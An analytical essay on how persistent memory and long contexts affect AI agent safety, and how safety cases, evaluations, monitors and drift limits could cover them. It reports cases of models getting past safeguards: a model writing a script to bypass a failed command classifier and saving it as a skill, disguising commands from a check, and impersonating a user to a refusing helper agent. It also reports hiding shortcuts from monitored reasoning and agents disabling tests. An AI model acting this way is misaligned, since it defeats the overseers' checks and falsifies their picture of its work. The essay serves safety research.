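Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether memory causes trouble even when it contains nothing unusual. They ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Failures kept mounting even for an agent without memory, partly because the emails grew more sensitive, so a count of failures over time could not isolate the effect of memory. They therefore froze copies of the memory at regular intervals, tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, and ran every request again with no memory.

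In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, failures caused by memory became more common as the memory grew. For example, an agent might use one diabetic patient's records in a reply to another. Systems that searched widely through old material eventually failed on 30 to 50% of requests, while one that kept only recent material often stayed between 10 and 20%. These figures overstate the everyday risk because the researchers picked requests on which at least one system had failed in a trial run. The rates were lower for randomly chosen requests, but they still rose. Shuffling the earlier interactions made little difference for most systems, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

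The same study tested two agents that work on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files, as Claude Code does. Each agent had saved a note describing a routine task that would expose a password or key if done carelessly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes about software work. All seven combinations of model and platform exposed secrets more often as the notes accumulated, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4's highest rate was 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, which is only two and six of 20 requests. The extra notes may have made handling passwords seem routine, or the agents may have paid less attention to safety instructions in a longer context. The second explanation would apply to any long document, saved or not.

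Stored preferences can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user who was, for example, impatient or careful with money, then looked at the settings the models chose when they used tools for unrelated work. The choices got worse in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so these rates again come from a stress test. If the coding agent had a note that the user hates waiting, it might set a time limit on the test suite that is too short for the tests to finish.

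Evidence from real products is scarcer. Willison quotes OpenAI's 2025 account of an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise cautions that research on memory has not yet established how common these failures are in deployed systems.

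Researchers have observed that saved text can weaken refusals, carry private facts into the wrong conversation and lead a system to adopt a policy after one lucky rating. This supports Herd's general claim that memory can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. It does not show a model revising its values, let alone a value spreading because it favours its own spread.

### Whether people can keep text memory in check

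Text memory is arguably about the most controllable form of learning an AI system could have. People can read it, correct it, delete it and limit its length. If an agent starts to disable tests, an engineer can search its notes for the reason, which nobody can do with weights. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats Claude Code as close to the ideal because the agent stores memories in plain language, has to make a visible request to write one, and lets people edit them.

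*Prosaic Continual Learning* (HunterJay, 2026) argues that text will also be good enough for most work. After each task, the model would write a few short notes to keep permanently in its context and fuller documentation to look up when needed. In HunterJay's illustration, the context holds a million tokens and each task needs half of them. An agent that does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens per task could work for 50 days before its notes filled the other half. By then a new model might be available to compress them. HunterJay thinks real notes could be much shorter. If text is good enough, developers may have little reason to adopt a form of memory that nobody can read.

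Reading everything becomes difficult when there are many agents. HunterJay puts 10,000 tokens at roughly 6,000 words, which would take a person about half an hour a day to read. That is feasible for one agent, but a company with a hundred agents would need 50 hours of reading a day, not counting the documentation. HunterJay also suggests training models to write better notes, with a penalty for length, but concedes that this could make the notes so dense that people find them hard to read.

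A reviewer who read everything could still miss the problem, because each patient's record in the simulated medical practice was accurate and belonged in the memory. The harm came from retrieving it for someone else. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved notes together before the model replies. It caught 97% of the failures in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. Its other scores suggest that nearly half of its alarms were false in the medical practice and about 60% in the registrar's office, so it would be better suited to triggering a response that takes little effort, such as answering again without the memory, than to calling in a human.

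Telling the agent to be careful with its memories helps less. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents on memories that contain misleading material, also found fixed instructions of this kind insufficient.

People can control stored text only if the product shows it to them. ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete it everywhere it appears, including in files and connected apps. Companies may also have reasons to show less. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, recalling that the team had planned to let users see their profiles but hid them after people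 took offence at what they found.

Some future systems may store what they learned as activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, instead of as text. The Cartridges method does this for documents. Such a system might remember more in less space, but nobody could look through its memory for a bad habit. Subramani and colleagues consider opaque memories especially risky when many instances share them. The form developers choose first may matter a lot. If they start with readable notes, they will build tools around the notes and rely on them to find bugs, which would make it harder to switch later.

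Sharing is a problem for readable memory too. Suppose twenty engineers each run an agent on the company's code, each session has a 0.1% chance of adding a harmful change to memory, and nobody removes these changes. If each agent has its own memory, each has about a 5% chance of being affected after fifty sessions. If all twenty share one memory, it accumulates a thousand sessions in the same time, and there is a 63% chance that every agent is affected. Text is also easy to copy. An agent trying to reproduce what it had learned would need only a few files, whereas an agent that had learned through its weights would need to steal the weights.

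*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that systems save as little as possible by default, in a form that people can review and revoke. Claude Code's two kinds of memory show how hard it is to do all of this at once. A shared CLAUDE.md reaches every colleague's agent, but it is kept in version control, so the team can review each change as it would review code. Auto memory stays on one engineer's machine, where a bad note does less damage but may go unreviewed for months. A company could let agents write freely to their private notes, delete those notes on a schedule, and move a lesson into the shared file only after an engineer approves it.

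## What evaluations and safety cases would have to cover

A company that leaves a coding agent alone with its repository for four days needs some reason to expect that the agent won't leave the tests disabled. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers and regulators have begun to use the format. It suits this dispute because whoever writes a safety case has to state its assumptions, including that a model will behave in a long, unfamiliar context as it did in testing.

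### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. The writer starts with a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false, and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test result or a log to support it. An argument explains why someone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim. An assumption is anything the argument relies on without showing that it is true.

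In a safety case for an aircraft's control system, the sub-claims concern components, processes and operating conditions, and the evidence can include formal proofs. Lee and colleagues explain that this approach works because engineers build each part to a specification and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Once accepted, the case largely stands until someone changes the design. Nobody writes a full specification for a language model, so developers discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that firm updates it.

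Lee and colleagues also describe comparative arguments, which hold that a system is no worse than some existing baseline. The company could easily make one for its agent, but the argument would be worth little, because the company's engineers already disable tests when they are short of time. An agent that disabled tests just as often would pass.

### A short case for the coding agent

Suppose the company instead makes the absolute claim that the agent will disable a failing test without an engineer's approval in fewer than one in a hundred jobs on this repository, each lasting up to four days. A short safety case might look like this.

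| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the same model, with the same settings, that the testers ran | The model's version name and a saved copy of the settings | Nothing important has changed in the software around the model |
| The agent disabled no test without approval in 300 test jobs | Logs, and a reviewer's reading of every change | The reviewer can recognise a wrongly disabled test |
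| The test jobs were like the jobs the company will give the agent | A comparison of their length, contents and saved notes | Behaviour in tested contexts carries over to deployed ones |
| Engineers can repair the damage in the few jobs that go wrong | Version history, and a review before each release | Somebody actually carries out the review |

The first row relies mostly on the weights being frozen. The second row supports the figure of one in a hundred because, by the 3/N rule, 300 independent jobs without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Neither the frozen weights nor those 300 jobs help with the third row, because clean logs can't be used to bound the failure rate in jobs that run longer than any the testers tried.

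Testers can support the claim in the third row by making their test contexts more like those in deployment, or by showing that the remaining differences have little effect on what the agent does.

### Making the tested contexts realistic

The most direct test gives the agent a whole job at full length. Its cost is easy to estimate. At each step the model processes its entire context again, mostly from the cache, so a job of $n$ steps that ends with $L$ tokens in the context, $G$ of them written by the model, costs roughly

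$$n\cdot\frac{L}{2}\cdot c_{\text{read}} + L\cdot c_{\text{write}} + G\cdot c_{\text{out}}$$

*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives Anthropic's prices per million tokens as $0.20 for reading from the cache, $5 for writing to it and $20 for output. Suppose a job takes 2,000 steps and fills a context of a million tokens, of which the model wrote 200,000. Cache reads would cost $200, cache writes $5 and output $4, for a total of $209. Three hundred such jobs would cost about $63,000, and ten thousand, enough for a bound of 0.03%, would cost about $2.1 million. A four-day job might fill the context several times over, which would raise these costs.

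A large developer can afford this, but reviewing the results is harder. An engineer who spent two hours on each of 300 jobs would need 600 hours. Developers therefore use other models for much of the judging, but those models have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

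Testers can save money by building a long history once, copying the session at a million tokens, and giving each copy a different failing test. Each further step costs about 20 cents, so a 20-step test costs about $4. Thirty histories with ten tests each would cost about $7,500, an eighth of the price of running the 300 tests as separate jobs.

But ten tests that share a history are not ten independent tests, because whatever the agent picked up from that history affects them all. A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. If $H$ histories have $B$ tests each, and ρ is the correlation between results that share a history, the tests are worth about

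$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{HB}{1+(B-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Testers also have to guess ρ, since a record without failures gives no way to estimate it.

Placing tests late also lets testers choose the history, as Menon and colleagues did with their drifting investment fund. Outside testers may now find this harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes "preserved thinking", a safeguard meant to make Claude's abilities harder to copy by preventing customers from editing its earlier context. It applies to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so a tester with a new account might be unable to insert a history in which Claude had already misbehaved.

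Replays sample from real use, so the histories don't have to be invented. The company could pick random moments from past jobs, restore the repository to its state at each moment and let a new model continue. The best evidence that this works comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who made fairly accurate forecasts by replaying ChatGPT conversations. To replay an agent's work, the company also has to reconstruct the tools and files and get permission to reuse what may be private work.

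A less obvious weakness of replays is that another model wrote the history. Anthropic seeds some of its tests with real internal sessions, but sparingly, partly because one model's transcripts aren't typical of the next model's and partly because the tests might fit one situation too closely. Past use is also a poor guide to jobs that nobody used to attempt. If the old model could work for two hours without help and the new one can work for a day, the replays will be much shorter than the contexts that matter most.

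Persistent memory makes realistic testing even harder. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains, developers can now automatically test a model in thousands of scenarios, but an agent in use may have months of accumulated notes. A tester could generate as many synthetic notes, but imitating the chains of cause and effect in real ones would be much harder. For example, a decision in March might explain a workaround in April and a rule in May. Subramani and colleagues see three options for developers: pay for synthetic memories, test copies of the deployed system at regular intervals, or test without realistic memory and hope the results carry over. They are cautiously optimistic that the third option will be enough if the memory is text and its effects are limited.

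The company is better placed to test this than the developer, because it has the real notes. Every month it can copy them, run the same tasks with the copy and with no memory, and compare the results, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. But each result describes only the notes as they stood on the day they were copied.

### Checking whether the remaining differences matter

Even the most realistic tests will differ in some way from the next real job, but testers can measure how much particular differences matter.

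One method, which Geng and colleagues used, is to ask the same questions before and after a long task. A tester could ask the coding agent when it is acceptable to disable a failing test, and also give the agent a failing test to deal with. Each question costs about 20 cents, even at the end of a million tokens. The tester should put the questions to copies of the session and then discard the copies. Otherwise the first round stays in the context and may change the answers in the second.

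The method can detect only changes that somebody thought to ask about. An agent might give the same answers as before but act differently, so the answers cannot replace the practical test. The tester also needs to compare a pair of fresh sessions, because answers can also differ by chance.

Metamorphic testing checks instead that behaviour stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Chan recommends it in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*. If a model gives output $y$ for input $x$, and $f$ is a change that should make no difference, then

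$$x \mapsto y \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) \mapsto y$$

Chan gives the example of a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. Even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030, a tester can compare the car's behaviour by day and by night without working out the right behaviour in each case again. This kind of comparison is useful for an agent whose tasks have no reference answers. A tester could rename the variables in the company's code, change the engineers' names or add manuals for unrelated software, then check whether the agent treats the same failing test the same way.

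The comparison needs many runs when the behaviour is rare. A tester needs about 590 runs with the change and 590 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in how often the agent disables a test, at the usual 5% significance threshold. With late placement at $4 a run, testing one kind of change on one history costs nearly $5,000.

Testers must also decide which changes count as irrelevant. Al-Tawaha and colleagues in effect ran a metamorphic test when they added harmless notes about software to an agent's memory, and the agents failed by exposing passwords more often. But the order of documents could reasonably matter if later documents correct earlier ones. An agent that disables every failing software test would pass a metamorphic test because it behaves consistently, and so would a model that keeps following a rule after new facts have made it harmful. Testers therefore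 also need some changes that should alter the agent's behaviour, such as a message in which an engineer approves disabling one particular software test.

Chan warns that nobody has yet applied metamorphic testing to models that learn continually, and expects that it will not be enough by itself. The technique is ready to use on models with frozen weights. Its results are also the closest thing to direct evidence for the third row of the safety case, since they show how much the agent's behaviour depends on details that will inevitably differ between tests and real jobs.

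### Narrowing the claim

The company can also change how it uses the agent, so that it has less to prove.

The simplest measure is to limit session length. If every session ends at 200,000 tokens, testers can cover the full range of lengths. Shorter sessions also cost much less to test, because the largest term in the cost grows with the square of the length when each step adds the same amount of text. A session of 400 steps and 200,000 tokens costs about $10 instead of $209, so 300 tests cost about $3,000.

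Forcing a reset after each task has much the same effect. But if the software passes a summary to the next session, the summary can carry a habit over, and the claim again has to cover a chain of sessions. Resets also make the agent lose useful knowledge and open the same files again, which customers may not accept. Help Net Security quotes a developer at the software company Clio who gave Opus 5.5 a task across six repositories and left it running unattended overnight for over 18 hours. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google raised the model's output limit from 64,000 tokens to one million.

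Reminders are meant to lower the failure rate without narrowing the range of contexts. The software could tell the agent every fifty steps, and after each compaction, that no test may be disabled without approval. This adds almost no overhead, but reminders had modest and uneven effects in the experiments by Dongre and colleagues, so the company cannot assume they will help. The tests have to include the same reminders at the same intervals as in deployment.

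Filters on what the agent saves are more promising, at least when memory is text. Subramani and colleagues point out that such a filter can examine what the agent kept, which is far less than everything it was shown. An incident in Anthropic's system card shows the need for one. When a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's commands had stopped working, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file. It then saved the trick as a skill, a file of instructions for later use, so that it could work around future outages. A filter for hostile content might well have let this through, since it reads like a practical tip. A better rule might let the agent save facts about the code freely but require a person's approval to save anything about permissions, checks or tests.

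Saved lessons can also make an agent safer. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept a model's weights frozen and updated its safety instructions, memory and permission rules after each task. Over 1,024 tasks, 18.0% ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 28.4% when the same components stayed fixed. The rate fell to 14.0% when a separate guard model, which judges whether an action is risky, was also retrained. However, the system learned from the benchmark's official verdict on each task, and a company seldom has such a reliable verdict on its own agent's work. Each update also produces a version of the system that nobody has tested.

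Monitoring changes the claim itself. Instead of arguing that the agent will hardly ever disable a test, the company can argue that hardly any disabled test will go unnoticed. Suppose the agent does it in a fraction $p$ of jobs and a monitor catches a fraction $d$ of those. The rate of unnoticed failures is

$$p\,(1-d)$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 90%, the chance that a job fails and the monitor misses it, $p(1-d)$, is 0.1%. Supporting that figure with job tests alone would take 3,000 clean jobs. Supporting $p$ and $d$ separately takes 300 clean jobs and a monitor that catches all 29 of 29 planted failures. A monitor that caught only 90% of failures would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. Each part then holds with 95% confidence, and both together with at least 90%. This approach needs far fewer tests, but it requires the planted failures to resemble the ones the agent would produce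 after days of work.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Chan notes that probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activations, perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and cost far less to run. To stop an agent from disabling tests, a plain script that rejects any change to the test settings might do better than either. Even a script needs testing against the agent. When a malfunctioning security check blocked all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, the model rewrote a routine one so that the check would not recognise it, but Anthropic's permission classifier blocked the rewritten command.

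With drift limits, the company would know when its evidence no longer applies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that a deployed model be required to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, and that crossing the limit automatically trigger a new evaluation. The proposal was meant for models whose weights change. Frozen weights stay exactly as they were when evaluated, so for those models the limit has to apply to behaviour.

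Suppose the agent disabled a test in 2% of the runs in its evaluation. Each evening, the company makes 50 copies of the session, gives each one a failing test, and stops the job if four or more disable it. If the rate hasn't changed, the check will raise a false alarm on about 2% of evenings. If the rate has risen to 10%, the check has a 75% chance of catching it on the first evening. At the prices above, this costs up to $200 an evening, about as much as the reading in the job.

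The Oxford post also proposes monitoring a model's internal mechanisms. If researchers had identified 50 features inside the model that make it refuse harmful requests, they could check that each one survived every update. In a frozen model all 50 survive by definition, so the useful check would be whether they still become active after a million tokens of the company's code. The post acknowledges that the tools for this are not mature. It also proposes separating stable components that hold safety behaviour from components that learn, which roughly describes a frozen model with a file of notes. Experiments on memory show that this separation alone does not keep the notes from weakening refusals.

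Finally, the company can give its results an expiry date. The Oxford post calls for "validity horizons", logs of what a system has learned, and continuous certification in place of a single approval. A calendar date makes sense for a model whose weights change all the time, but the conditions of use are a better basis for a frozen model. Its results might expire when the supplier releases a new version, the agent's notes pass 25 kilobytes, someone connects a new tool, or jobs start to exceed the longest one tested. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a safety case after each round of testing and a public registry that stores approved versions. An auditor would then be able to see what evidence was current on the day something went wrong.

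### When testing teaches the model to pass

Chan and the Oxford post both object to this repeated testing because a model that keeps learning while it faces the same evaluations will also learn from them, and may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Chan considers this especially likely when the learning signal is implicit, because then nobody has decided whether the model should learn from the tests. Chan leaves open whether anyone can design evaluations that avoid this effect and take few enough resources to run often.

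The objection does not apply to a frozen model that starts each test in a fresh context, because the thousandth run begins from the same state as the first. The model may well recognise that it is in a test, but repeated testing does not make it better at recognising this.

If an agent takes notes during an evaluation, the evaluation can change how it behaves later. The agent could record that a failing test with a certain odd file name usually comes before a review, and then behave well whenever it sees such a name. Repeated checks within one long session could have the same effect. In both cases, evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent and deleting it afterwards, along with anything it saved.

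People can also fit a system to its tests without the model learning anything. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its agent's instructions, runs 50 tests on each and keeps one with a clean record. If the agent's true failure rate is 5% under every version, each version has about an 8% chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one has it is about 80%. In that case, the company would deploy an agent that has a perfect score but still fails 5% of the time. It should hold back some tests and run them only once, on the final version.

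Developers face the same temptation between releases, with more serious effects, because they can train the next model on whatever the tests reveal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning because training was changing its weights. A model with frozen weights cannot learn to do this during deployment, but it may have already learned it in training.

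### What developers reported in autumn 2026

Anthropic's account of its methods is the most detailed. For the September 2026 system card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Another model conducted each investigation. It could write the instructions, simulate users and tools, write some of the tested model's responses, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Some investigations gave the tested model a real coding environment with copies of Anthropic's own codebases. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

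This resembles the coding agent's situation closely in content, but less so in length. Anthropic lists the audit's blind spots and acknowledges that it may take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving and that compaction can change how a model acts. The audit simulates compaction but has "more limited coverage of long trajectories". Long context has its own heading only in the capabilities chapter, which covers how well the model works. Persistent memory appears in neither the list of blind spots nor the card's section headings.

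The scores would also be hard to use in the company's safety case. Anthropic does not draw its scenarios from the distribution of real use, and says the scores are valuable primarily for comparing models. A low score is therefore evidence that a new model is better than an old one, but not an estimate of how many jobs will go wrong. Anthropic also concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, which it regards as an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

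Its monitoring of internal use gives figures closer to real rates. Fable 5.1 got around restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). In one case, a helper agent refused to post a review without the user's direct order, so Fable started another helper and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review. The rate per job can be much higher than the rate per completion, because a long job contains many completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion were independent, about 18% of jobs with 2,000 completions would include such an event. The true share is probably lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the events are likely to cluster in a few sessions. A safety case about jobs needs the rate per job, which the card does not give.

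Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, "though it still has limits". That addresses two of the blind spots in the earlier card. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports results from multi-turn conversations about harmful subjects. Compared with Opus 5, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, so a single overall score would have hidden a decline. Anthropic tested malicious agentic use without the extra safeguards it applies in production. That is sensible for learning about the model, but a safety case for the product needs results with the safeguards on.

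Outside testers had less time than a thorough test of long jobs would need. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, which is enough for only two four-day jobs in succession, although a tester could run many side by side. METR tested capabilities on five tasks to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment.

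Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards during use and monitoring after launch, and its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. According to Dragan and Popa, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These findings support a claim that the model does not work against its overseers, but they are little evidence about an agent that slowly adopts a company's bad habits, which could happen without any attempt to evade oversight.

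The blogger thezvi reviewed the 217-page report in *Gemini 4 Argon* and found that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than Google's earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Thezvi also complains of scores that readers cannot interpret. This is a serious defect for the third row of the company's safety case, because a score supports a claim about deployment only if the reader knows how long the test contexts were, where they came from and what the model had in memory.

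OpenAI's replays used realistic contexts, but the main forecasts left out coding agents. Anthropic has tested agents in realistic coding environments, but with invented scenarios. An evaluation could combine the two approaches by sampling real agent jobs, restoring each one at a late stage with its notes, and counting failures per job. No developer has yet published results from such an evaluation for jobs that last several days. The company with the repository could run one on a small scale, because it already has the code, the notes and the logs of past jobs, and it knows which tests its engineers have disabled.
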